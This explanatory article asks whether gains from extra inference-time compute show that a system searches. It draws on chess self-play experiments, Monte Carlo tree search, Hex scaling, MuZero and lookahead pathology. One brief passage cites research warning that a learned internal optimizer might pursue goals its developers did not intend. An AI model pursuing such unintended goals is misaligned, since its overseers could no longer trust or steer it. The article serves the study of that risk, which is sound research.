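# Returns to inference-time compute as evidence of search

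## What counts as search, and what are returns to inference compute?

Inference-time compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation that an artificial intelligence (AI) system uses on a single problem after training. A chess program uses it to examine positions before it moves, and a language model uses it to write out its reasoning before it answers. Some systems perform much better with more of it, while others hardly change. Many researchers suspect that the systems that improve are searching, meaning that they work through possible courses of action and pick the best one, and that the others only apply rules of thumb they acquired in training.

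Returns to inference compute are an attractive clue to whether a neural network searches because they are easy to measure by changing a time limit and recording the score. Working out the network's algorithm from its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts and its behaviour depends on, is slow and uncertain.

### Search, plans, look-ahead and heuristics

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the more careful definitions of search. It studies a small network playing a puzzle game in which boxes must be pushed onto targets in a maze and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The paper defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a search algorithm as one that generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. The plans may be partial and the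 evaluation rough, but the system must choose among competing plans.

Look-ahead is a weaker notion than search. A system looks ahead if it represents future steps along some line of action and uses them to decide what to do now, whether or not it compares that line with another. A heuristic goes straight from features of the present situation to an action or a score, without representing future steps. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the knight fork, a move with which a knight attacks two pieces at once. A player can look ahead to work out what a fork will win, or can follow a heuristic and play forks because of what they look like on the board.

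All of these methods can be tried on a chess puzzle in the same paper. White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The line has three moves, counting each player's turn as one.

Suppose a program solves the puzzle by search. It considers the knight move and two alternatives, works out Black's best reply to each, and scores the results by counting pieces, with a knight worth three pawns. If it stops there, it rejects the knight move, which leaves White the equivalent of three pawns down, and picks one of the alternatives. If it looks one move further, it finds the checkmate and switches to the knight move, so the extra computation changes its answer from wrong to right.

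Now suppose another program has a memorised rule: when a knight can reach g6 and a rook can reach h4, play the knight to g6. It solves the puzzle instantly, and an extra hour would make no difference. But if a black bishop is added that can capture on h4, the rule still gives the knight move, which may now just lose a knight. The searching program finds that the third move no longer gives checkmate and scores the line accordingly.

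A human player might do something in between, which is look-ahead without search: following the knight line to checkmate and playing it without considering any other line. Ignoring the other lines does no harm here, since none can beat a forced checkmate, but in most positions whether a line is worth playing depends on the alternatives.

Real programs combine search and heuristics. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for learning board games through self-play, has a neural network that suggests promising moves and a tree search that explores them, so learned heuristics guide its search. The relevant contrast is between systems that search and systems that use only heuristics.

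Researchers draw the boundary of search in different places. Jenner and colleagues examined the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The network takes in a position and outputs a preference over moves, and they ran it without the engine's usual tree search. They claim that it looks ahead along a single line of moves, but say they did not test whether it compares lines, "what one might call search". In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. A network that kept improving one plan could meet that standard but not the definition of search that Taufeeque and colleagues use.

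Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, measured planning by a network's behaviour rather than defining it by the network's inner workings. They considered a network that had learned from examples to imitate a planning process almost perfectly. It would behave with the same foresight despite having no explicit look-ahead, and they doubted that a definition of planning should exclude it.

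The stricter vocabulary still seems worth keeping, because evidence that a system represents its own next few moves does not show that it compared them with alternatives.

### Three ways to spend compute

Compute in a tree search is measured in nodes, the positions that the program adds to its tree of possible futures. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, ran trained programs with trees of between 1 and 512 nodes. For one of those programs, *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) gives a figure of about 4.12 million arithmetic operations per node, so the program's largest tree used roughly 2.1 billion operations per move.

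Compute can also go into extra serial steps, each of which builds on the one before. A recurrent network feeds its internal state back into itself, so an experimenter can let it run for longer by repeatedly showing it the same situation and ignoring the actions it proposes. Taufeeque and colleagues call these thinking steps. Their Sokoban network applies three layers three times at every step, so six thinking steps give it 54 more layers of computation before it has to move. Language models get serial steps by writing text. Each token (a word or a piece of one) takes one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output, and every later pass can use the text so far. The intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and a reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by rewarding correct answers, to write a long one.

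The remaining option is parallel sampling, in which the model answers the same question many times independently, and then a vote or a checker picks one answer. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) also lists hybrids, in which a model drafts several lines of reasoning in parallel and then refines or selects among them. Tree search is something of a hybrid too, because extending a line is serial work, while adding alternatives at the same depth is closer to parallel work.

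### The returns curve and Elo

A returns curve shows how performance changes with inference-time compute while the trained system stays the same. Comparing a model with a newer one that has a longer time limit does not give such a curve, because both the model and the compute change. Jones measured returns curves for programs that play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. He trained every program with a 64-node search, then varied only the size of the search tree in play. The resulting curves are S-shaped, with a steep stretch between two flatter ones. Since returns can be flat over part of the range even for programs that certainly search, "flat returns" means little without the range of compute.

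The horizontal axis of such a curve is almost always logarithmic, so each doubling of compute takes up the same width. This is partly for legibility, since on an ordinary axis the step from 256 to 512 nodes would fill half of Jones's plot. It is also because gains tend to come with each multiplication of compute. If a player has 30 legal moves in a typical position, a program that examines every line needs 30 times the compute to search one move deeper, so its depth grows with the logarithm of its compute. Sampling follows a similar pattern. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once a model has solved the easy problems, solving each new one by drawing more samples often takes exponentially more compute.

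The vertical axis needs a measure of strength, and for games this is usually Elo, the rating system of tournament chess. Ratings predict results through the gap between two players. If one player's rating is higher by d points, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, which is odds of 10 to 1. Inverting the formula gives the lead d for an expected score p: d = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)). If a program with two seconds per move scores 75% against a copy of itself with one second, the extra second added about 191 points.

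Elo has weaknesses, as Jones notes. Ratings are relative, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing, and he had to anchor his scale by setting perfect play at zero. They also assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings carry no information.

Elo can also rate work other than games. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, applied it to AI agents that optimise code over long sessions. Raw scores are hard to compare across these tasks because the units differ, and a rise from 80% to 81% may be far harder than one from 50% to 60%. So they compared the best solution found at one budget with the best found at another, and counted the higher score as a win.

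They also prove how much pure repetition raises an Elo rating. Suppose one side makes n independent attempts at a task, the other makes m, and the side with the best attempt wins. If all the attempts come from the same distribution and ties do not occur, each is equally likely to be the best, so the first side wins with probability n / (n + m). Those are odds of n to m, which correspond to an Elo gap of 400 × log10(n/m), a straight line when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic axis. For any task that meets these conditions, ten times as many attempts add 400 points and twice as many add about 120.

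Jones had noticed something close to this in Hex, where a program with twice the compute of its opponent won roughly two thirds of its games. He was measuring training compute, not inference compute. He compared the result to a contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins, but given the evidence he had, he treated the resemblance as a coincidence.

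### Anytime algorithms

AI researchers had a theory of such curves long before language models. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) imagined a robot that must recognise objects on a conveyor belt and react before they reach the end. The objects arrive irregularly, so the robot sometimes has plenty of time to analyse an image and sometimes almost none. A procedure that gives no answer until it finishes works badly for this robot. Dean and Boddy proposed anytime algorithms, which a controller can suspend, resume or stop at any moment. These algorithms return an answer whenever they stop, and the answer improves with time in some well-behaved way.

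An algorithm's performance profile is the quality of its answer as a function of time. Dean and Boddy sorted these profiles by shape. A one-shot procedure has no value until a fixed time, then has its full value. The memorised chess rule is one-shot with a very short delay. Other profiles rise in a straight line, with or without a ceiling. Under diminishing returns, each extra second adds no more than the one before. A curve that is straight on a logarithmic time axis shows diminishing returns on an ordinary one, because each doubling of time adds the same gain but takes twice as long as the last.

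Their examples of such procedures included heuristic search and the iterative approximations of numerical analysis, in which a computer repeatedly refines one estimate. They took a procedure whose profile they knew and asked how to divide the robot's time. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveyed the same control problem for systems that combine several anytime algorithms. Inferring the kind of procedure from an observed profile is a different problem.

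### The two inferences

Guez and colleagues gave an early, explicit argument for inferring search from rising returns to compute. They argued that an agent that plans should generalise to new situations, learn from relatively little data, and make good use of additional thinking time, so that "the more the algorithm thinks, the better its performance should be". A planner can use the time to examine more consequences, which should matter most where mistakes are irreversible. Their Sokoban agent solved more levels when given extra steps before its first move, and they counted this as one of several signs of planning. Bush and colleagues call the ability to gain from extra compute a "planning-like property", though they warn that other mechanisms might produce it.

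Writers on language models also link inference compute to search. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) begins with AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of tree search, and calls it natural to apply the same idea to language models. Its example is OpenAI's reasoning model o1, whose accuracy on competition mathematics rose with test-time compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) says that using compute at inference is often a matter of searching for a correct reasoning path rather than of the model's inherent knowledge.

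The inference from flat returns to heuristics assumes that a heuristic works like a memorised rule, so more time doesn't help once it has produced its answer. Taufeeque and colleagues nearly build this assumption into their measurements. They subtract the success rate with no thinking steps from the rate with eight and call the difference the "planning effect". On medium-difficulty levels, this difference shrank during training. If the label is right, the network was planning less on those levels and relying more on what it had already learned. Psychologists have similarly taken strong play in fast chess as a sign that experts recognise good moves instead of calculating them.

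Some of the interest in these inferences comes from AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally, and such a system might pursue goals its developers did not intend.

Both inferences start from the claim that systems that search do better with more compute. If that is always true, a system with flat returns is not searching. Concluding that it runs on learned heuristics also requires assuming that search and learned heuristics are the only possibilities. Inferring search from rising returns requires a separate premise, that only search produces them, which the original claim does not support.

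## How much do game programs gain from searching more?

People wrote the search procedures in chess programs, so a program's curve of playing strength against compute shows what returns look like when search is known to cause them. Researchers have plotted such curves since the late 1970s and have disagreed about their shape for much of that time.

### Chess programs against themselves

A traditional chess program examines its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on to a set depth, measured in plies. A ply is one player's turn. The program then scores the final positions with an evaluation function, a formula that counts material and other features.

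In 1982 Ken Thompson measured the gain from searching one ply deeper by having his machine Belle, then the world computer-chess champion, play copies of itself that searched one ply less. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that the deeper copy was on average 246 Elo points stronger, which is a score of about 80%, and that the gain did not shrink between 3 and 8 plies. Thompson and Condon repeated the test in 1983 at 4 to 9 plies and got 217 points.

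If each extra ply multiplies the compute by 5.5, which is plausible for programs that skip moves that cannot matter, then 246 points per ply is 100 points per doubling of compute. Two other experiments measured doublings directly. The program TechMate gained 156 points per doubling of its time, and Zugzwang gained 109 points per doubling of its speed over nine consecutive doublings.

Almost everyone had expected the gains to taper off. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) noted in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that in Othello and checkers each further ply was worth less than the one before, while in chess a program that searched one ply deeper kept scoring about 80% against the shallower version. They argued that chess has diminishing returns too, but that the experiments hid them because the programs made many errors and games between copies of one program ran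 abnormally long. A long game full of errors gives the deeper searcher many chances to gain an advantage, so a small edge per move can still produce a lopsided score. In a companion paper, *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) called the linear gains in chess misleading.

Heinz thought the matches were too short for the data to support either side. The standard error of a score w over n games is √(w(1 − w)/n). Thompson's matches had 20 games each. A score of 75% over 20 games has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. That range corresponds to an Elo advantage of about 40 to 480 points. Heinz estimated that detecting diminishing returns requires at least 1,000 games per match.

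He then ran such an experiment with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. It played seven matches against itself, 14,650 games in total, with one side always searching a ply deeper. The seven-ply version scored 72.5% against the six-ply version, a gain of 169 points. The gain per ply then fell steadily, through 137, 118, 112 and 101, to 84 points for twelve plies against eleven. With 95% confidence, the gains from the sixth and seventh plies were larger than those from the ninth onwards. Heinz could not determine exactly how the gains declined. His data allowed for a single drop at around eight plies, though he thought this very unlikely.

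As depth increased, the deeper program's wins dropped from 56% to 36% of games and its draws rose from 31% to 52%, while its losses stayed at about 11%. Its gains fell because it found fewer mistakes by its opponent that were large enough to turn into a win.

Draws also limit the Elo gain a match can show. *time odds matches*, a page on modern engines playing with unequal time, puts the draw rate between top engines at 80 to 90%. If 90% of the games in a match are drawn and the stronger side wins all the rest, it scores 55%, an Elo lead of only 35 points. More compute could therefore improve every decision an engine makes and still add little to its measured Elo.

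Other experiments measure how often deeper search changes a program's choice of move, rather than who wins. Heinz describes one in which Crafty searched 347 positions to 14 plies. At each ply from 9 to 14, its preferred move changed in 15 to 17% of positions, and this rate hardly fell with depth. If Fritz behaved similarly, deeper search was still often changing its move at depths where the Elo gain had halved, but the changes were worth less. In 2007 Guid and Bratko ran a similar experiment on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that the diminishing returns depended on the value of the position and the quality of the program's evaluation function, so a returns curve does not measure the search procedure alone.

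### How Monte Carlo tree search works

The programs above search all their main lines to about the same depth. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows its tree unevenly, searching mostly the lines that look best so far. Each step, called a simulation, adds one position to the tree.

A simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At every position it has to pick a move to follow. Alsakka (2026), in *Efficient Thinking*, a self-published paper about a small chess network, uses the common rule of following the move with the highest value of

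Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that went through this move, on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the weight the neural network gives the move before any search. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves with a high P that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as visits to the move accumulate.

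When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and runs the network once. The network estimates the expected result and gives a preference for each possible next move. Older versions of MCTS instead played random moves to the end of the game and used the outcome, which is where "Monte Carlo" comes from. The program then updates every average along the path with this result, working back up the tree. A value of 0.7 for one player is 0.3 for the other, so the program subtracts the value from 1 at each level. When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

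The chess puzzle from the previous section shows how the budget can change the move. White wins by giving up the knight on g6. Suppose the network gives one quiet move a preference of 0.6, another quiet move 0.3, and the knight move only 0.1, and let c be 1. After 100 simulations the first quiet move has 75 visits and an average of 0.55, and the second has 23 visits and an average of 0.50. The knight move has 2 visits, which returned 0.35 and 0.25 because White was simply a knight down. The three scores are now:

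- first quiet move: 0.55 + 0.6 × 10/76 = 0.629
- second quiet move: 0.50 + 0.3 × 10/24 = 0.625
- knight move: 0.30 + 0.1 × 10/3 = 0.633

The knight move is narrowly ahead, so simulation 101 follows it, reaches the rook move to h4 and finds checkmate, which counts as 1. The average for the knight move jumps to 0.53, and nearly every later simulation follows it too. At about 175 simulations, the knight move overtakes the first quiet move in visits. The program therefore plays the quiet move with a budget of 100 simulations and the knight sacrifice with a budget of 200.

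### AlphaZero and its relatives

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced the chess version of DeepMind's AlphaZero. With one minute per move, AlphaZero beat the engine Stockfish by 64 points to 36. A blog post on the match, *truth from zero* (2017), translates this into a lead of only about 100 Elo. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, or about 4.8 million and 4.2 billion positions per move. Examining a position clearly doesn't add the same amount of playing strength in every program.

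The paper also plots the strength of both programs against thinking time, with Stockfish at 40 milliseconds per move as the reference. Chess programmers have argued about this comparison. In the forum thread *Bad scaling of AlphaZero to long time control (LTC)?* (2018), Laskos discussed a similar plot, from DeepMind's later paper, that seemed to show AlphaZero scaling badly at long thinking times. He suspected that unusual match conditions had distorted the plot. Another thread, *Scaling of Lc0 at high Leela Ratio*, reports matches between Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, and Stockfish 10 at four time limits, each four times as long as the one before. Leela scored 46.5%, 51.5%, 47.5% and 40%. The last match had only 20 games, and the error margins are wide enough to allow for anything from a modest improvement to a decline.

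A match like this measures only the difference in strength between the two programs at a given thinking time, so even thousands of games could not show how much either gains from more time. If both get 64 times as much time and both become 300 points stronger, the score between them stays the same.

Alsakka froze a network of 3.45 million parameters and rated it against Stockfish opponents of fixed strength, changing only the number of simulations. Without search, choosing each move with a single forward pass, the network rated 2448. With 800 simulations per move it rated 2734, and four further doublings took it to 2780, 2839, 2903 and 2967, a gain of about 58 points per doubling. The curve had not flattened at 12,800 simulations, when a move took roughly 14 seconds. The margins of error are between 76 and 115 points, so the total rise is well supported but the gain from any single doubling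 is not. The data would also fit a curve in which the gains slowly shrink.

He also combined the same network with a traditional fixed-depth search. Its rating rose steadily up to six plies, then levelled off at about 2550. The evidence for a plateau is thin because it rests on the last two depths, and the rating of the network without search varies between 1661 and 2187 across the rows of that comparison. If the plateau is real, how much the same network gains from more search depends on the search procedure.

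Alsakka's results also support Heinz's lesson. On a rating scale with an error of 89 points, a modified MCTS seemed to match the ordinary version in a fifth of the computing time. But when he ran thousands of direct games between them, the modified version was about 200 points weaker with the same number of simulations.

In Go, the gain from more search time also shrinks as a program gets stronger. According to *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, another forum thread, doubling the program Crazy Stone's time added 0.87 dan (a grade on the Go rating scale) when it played at 3 dan, and 0.63 dan when it played at 6 dan.

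### Hex from 3×3 to 9×9

Jones produced much more systematic curves by choosing a game small enough to play hundreds of millions of times. He used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had each pair trained on the same board size play 1,024 games. As a check, he tested the best snapshots against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, and they were competitive.

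For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating any network had reached with a given amount of training compute. The curve starts flat at random play, climbs, then levels off at perfect play. During the climb, each tenfold increase in training compute adds 500 Elo. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed to rise above random play by four and the compute needed for perfect play by seven. The curves were smooth, though Jones had wondered whether strength would jump at some point, as it might if a network suddenly found a key insight.

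He then varied the size of the search tree used in play for snapshots trained on the 9×9 board, which gave the S-shaped curves described earlier. Training and search can substitute for each other. With ten times as much training, a program needs about one-fifteenth as much search to play at the same strength, until the tree has only one node and the network plays unaided. This trade-off surprised Jones, who had expected to need much less compute at test time than in training. He attributed it to search having to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it across all the positions the program may meet.

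If a tree 15 times larger is worth the same 500 points as ten times the training, then a tree ten times larger is worth 500 / log10(15), or about 425 points. This is an estimate because it combines a figure fitted to all the boards with one from the 9×9 board, and it holds only on the steep part of the curve.

### A model with no tree in it

Jones got his comparison between Hex and a contest of random draws from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The math is the same as for the repeated attempts in the previous section, so a player with twice as many draws as the opponent wins 2/3 of the time, and a player with ten times as many has an advantage of exactly 400 Elo.

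The players in this model don't look at positions, predict replies or use one attempt to improve the next. Yet they gain 400 points per tenfold increase, close to the 425 estimated for tree search in Hex and the 500 for training.

To compare such slopes, Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, translated them into exponents. If a rating rises in a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic axis, a player with compute X beats a player with compute Y with probability

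p = 1 / (1 + (Y/X)^α),

where α is the gain per tenfold increase divided by 400. The random-number model has α = 1. Jones's Hex results give about 1.3 for training compute, so the model is close but not exact. With his rounded slope of 500 points, the player with twice the compute should win about 70% of games, not 67%. It would take roughly 600 games to tell these two percentages apart with 95% confidence.

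Neumann and Gros ran the same kind of training experiment on Connect Four and Pentago, where players try to line up four and five pieces respectively. They got α = 0.55 in both games, far below Hex. At that value, a tenfold increase in compute adds 220 Elo points, and a player with twice the compute should win about 59% of games. They could not explain the difference from Hex, but suggested that the games or the design of the networks might be responsible.

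The rates are easier to compare per doubling. The conversions for Hex, Connect Four and Pentago are arithmetic from the published slopes.

| System | Compute that varied | Elo per doubling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechMate (chess) | search time | 156 | Heinz |
| Hex programs | training compute | about 150 | Jones |
| Hex programs, 9×9 board | nodes in the tree | about 128 | Jones |
| Random-number model | number of draws | 120 | Jones |
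| Zugzwang (chess) | search speed | 109 | Heinz |
| Connect Four and Pentago programs | training compute | about 66 | Neumann and Gros |
| Small chess network | 800 to 12,800 simulations | about 58 | Alsakka |

The random-number model's rate falls in the middle of the rates for programs that search. Neither its rate nor its straight-line curve on a logarithmic axis is enough to distinguish it from them.

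Small changes to the model would produce slopes across the same range. If the attempts partly repeat one another, ten times as many attempts contain fewer than ten times as many independent ones, and the slope drops below 400. If the player samples at every move instead of once per game, it has the advantage dozens of times in a game, and the slope can exceed 400. So a slope that differs from 400 does not rule out blind sampling either. The model generously assumes that picking the best attempt takes no compute and never goes wrong. A real sampler needs a way to judge its attempts, and in chess or Hex, judging positions reliably is most of the difficulty.

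How much strength extra search adds also depends on how much compute the network needs to run. In a further experiment on Connect Four, Neumann and Gros gave networks of different sizes the same total compute per move, so a small network could run up to about a hundred times as many simulations as a large one. Strength at first rose with network size, even though the larger networks searched less. The trend broke past a certain size, which seemed to be larger when the networks had more compute per move. Knowing that a program used its compute well is therefore not enough to tell whether it used that compute on search or on a better network.

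Larger networks do not always make a program stronger when the amount of search is fixed. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) gave every program 300 simulations per move. In Checkers and the seed-capturing board game Oware, programs became weaker once their networks grew past a certain size. They traced this to late-game positions, which are unusually frequent in these two games. The larger networks got better at those positions but worse at the early ones, which matter more.

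The curves for Hex, Connect Four and Pentago flatten near perfect play, but the simple random-number model's curve never does. It would flatten if we also assumed that one attempt in ten is a perfect game and that two perfect games count as a draw. A player with 64 attempts would then have at least one perfect game 99.9% of the time, so doubling to 128 attempts would gain almost nothing. The stronger side would start drawing instead of winning, much as Fritz 6 did at twelve plies.

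## Can a program that searches fail to gain from more search?

We can test whether flat returns to compute imply learned heuristics by looking at programs whose code contains a search. If some of them stop improving when they search more, a flat curve alone cannot rule out search.

### MuZero in Go and on Atari

The best-studied case is MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of each game, so its tree search uses a simulator that returns the exact position after each move. MuZero has no such simulator, so it learns a model of its environment and searches inside that model (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

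MuZero's model consists of three learned functions. A representation function turns recent observations, such as a Go board or frames of a video game, into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs preferences over actions and an estimate of future reward. MCTS runs much as it does in AlphaZero, except that it moves through hidden states instead of real positions. Training only requires the hidden states to support accurate predictions of immediate reward, future reward and action preferences, so they need not resemble the board or the screen. MuZero compares many lines of action by their predicted results, so it searches even in the strict sense.

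Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Go with 800 simulations per move, which took about a tenth of a second, and then gave the trained program up to 10 seconds per move. Its strength kept rising with more time, and it matched AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also ran the test on 57 Atari games, where they had trained MuZero with 50 simulations per search. The mean score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and dipped a little. MuZero already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. They suggest that the learned model may be less accurate for Atari than for Go, and that the policy network may have absorbed the benefits of search during training. The first explanation would mean that the search goes wrong, and the second that it has nothing to add.

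### What MuZero's search contributes

During MuZero's training, the network learns to imitate the search's results, and the search picks the actions, which determine the situations the network learns from. After training, the search still picks the actions. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effects of these uses of search by training versions of MuZero with some of them removed.

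"On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning" used eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small Pac-Man clone called Minipacman, Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated control problems (balancing the double pendulum Acrobot, making a cheetah run and making a humanoid stand up). It scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

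A minimal version, which looked one step ahead to compute its training targets and otherwise followed the policy network, had a median score of 46.7. Using the full search only for the training targets raised this to 68.5, and using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7. Doing both raised it to 90.3, and also searching in the finished program added only 9.7 points more.

Hamrick and colleagues then took trained MuZero programs and varied the number of simulations up to 625, far beyond the 10 to 50 used in training. They did this with the learned model and again with the real environment simulator in its place. They left Go out of this experiment. In the table, a trend counts as rising or falling if the rank correlation between score and simulations was statistically significant.

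| Task | Score without search in the finished program | More simulations, learned model | More simulations, real simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6 | rises | rises |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | no clear trend | rises |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | rises | rises |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | no clear trend | rises |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | no clear trend | rises |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | falls | rises |
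| Hero | 100.3 | no clear trend | no clear trend |

In the finished program, search substantially improved performance only on Acrobot and 9×9 Go. With the learned model, the median score at 625 simulations was 4.7 percentage points lower than at the original budget. All these programs run a tree search before every action, so flat returns do not show that a program isn't searching.

The flat curves in Hero may correctly show that the policy network accounts for all of the program's performance and search adds nothing, but that would tell us how much search contributes, not whether the program searches. Even as a measure of contribution, a curve can mislead, because it shows the effect of adding a little more search rather than the total effect of search. MuZero solved 97% of Sokoban levels with 25 simulations and 85% with none, so a test that began at 25 simulations would miss that gain.

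### The task is already solved

The simplest cause of a flat curve is that the program has no room to improve. A game of Pong ends when one player reaches 21 points, and in the Atari results of Schrittwieser and colleagues, MuZero won by the full 21 points on average, so more search cannot raise its score. The plateaus at perfect play in Hex have the same cause. In Sokoban, a program that solves 97% of levels can gain at most 3 percentage points.

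A program can also stop gaining from search before it reaches the maximum score. If the policy network already prefers the action that a longer search would choose, searching longer does not change the program's choice. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) mentions this as one explanation for the results of Hamrick and colleagues, since the policy may have converged to the optimal one. This cannot explain the result in Ms. Pacman, where the same networks scored much higher when they searched with the real simulator.

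Testing on harder problems will usually reveal saturation. If more compute improves performance on levels the program often fails, the curve was flat on the easier levels because they left little room for improvement.

### The program searches a wrong model

A search finds the best plan according to its model, so if the model is wrong, a longer search may only find a better way to exploit the model's errors. Small errors also compound. A model with a 5% chance of going wrong at each step predicts ten steps correctly only about 60% of the time.

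He et al. measured such errors in MuZero programs trained on two small control problems, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions from a given situation with the reward those actions earned. The predictions were nearly perfect for very short sequences but were worse for longer sequences and for sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose.

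MuZero learns its model from its own play, so the model is most accurate for the actions MuZero usually takes. To find better actions, the search has to consider unusual ones, where the model is least reliable.

He and colleagues then tested how well the model supports planning. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the value network's estimates with random playouts inside the model, and ran MCTS with and without guidance from the policy network. Without guidance, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance, more simulations helped in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than they did with a true model. In Breakout, the search never beat the policy network acting alone. He and colleagues concluded that the policy network also protects the search by keeping it on action sequences the model predicts well. But a search confined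 to familiar actions has little chance of finding a better one.

The simulator experiment of Hamrick and colleagues is the most direct evidence that a wrong model can flatten a curve. In Ms. Pacman, with the same network and search procedure, more simulations in the learned model did not raise the score, while 625 simulations in the real simulator more than doubled it. The gain is probably inflated, because the simulator also reveals things the player cannot see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. In most tasks a better model helped only slightly, with a median gain over the original budget of about 2 percentage points.

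### The evaluations are noisy

A search's estimates of its final positions contain errors, which can make its choices worse. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with a breadth-first search that tried every action at one depth before going deeper, ignored the policy network and chose the action with the highest value found. Performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to evaluate each one once, yet choosing the one with the highest estimate was substantially worse than following the policy network. They attribute this to the value network's large errors about the results of actions the policy rarely takes. Choosing the highest estimate then tends to pick the action with the most overestimated value.

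*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) showed that in an infinite class of games, searching deeper makes the decision "more and more random". Researchers call this lookahead pathology. For a long time, nearly everyone had assumed that deeper search makes up for noisy evaluations.

A small case shows how it happens. Suppose every position is either won or lost for White, and each player always has two moves. A player in a winning position has exactly one move that keeps the win. A program judges any position correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. White must choose between move A, which wins, and move B, which loses. The program picks the move that looks won, and tosses a coin if both look the same. If A looks won with probability a, and B with probability b, it picks A with probability

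(1 + a − b) / 2.

With a one-ply search, the program evaluates the positions after A and B directly, so a is 0.9, b is 0.1, and it picks the right move 90% of the time.

With a two-ply search, the program judges the positions after Black's replies and assumes that Black will choose the one that looks worst for White. Both replies to A leave White winning, so A looks won only if the program judges both correctly, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After B, one reply wins for Black and the other leaves White winning. B looks won only if the program misjudges the first and judges the second correctly, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The program now picks the right move (1 + 0.81 − 0.09) / 2 = 86% of the time.

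Continuing the calculation gives 83% at three plies, 77% at four, 73% at five and 67% at six. A coin toss would give 50%. Each extra ply doubles the number of judgments, and the program treats all of them as correct, so a single error can change its evaluation of a whole line.

Nau later proved that, for evaluation functions with certain properties, pathology occurs in any game tree where each position has enough moves. The chess programs of the previous section still gained reliably from searching deeper because real games break assumptions made in the small case. One assumption is that positions have only two values. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) reports that models with two values tend to be pathological, while a model with real-valued positions was not. Another is that a winning position is always next to a losing one. In chess, a player who is a queen ahead is usually still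 a queen ahead after most replies.

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues brought these explanations together in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010). They found that pathology was strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and evaluations that take few distinct values. It was not widespread in real games, but it occurred in some parts of chess and in versions of the board game Kalah. Pathology can also affect a single agent with no opponent. To remedy this, *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) proposes that a path-finding program should choose automatically how far to look ahead.

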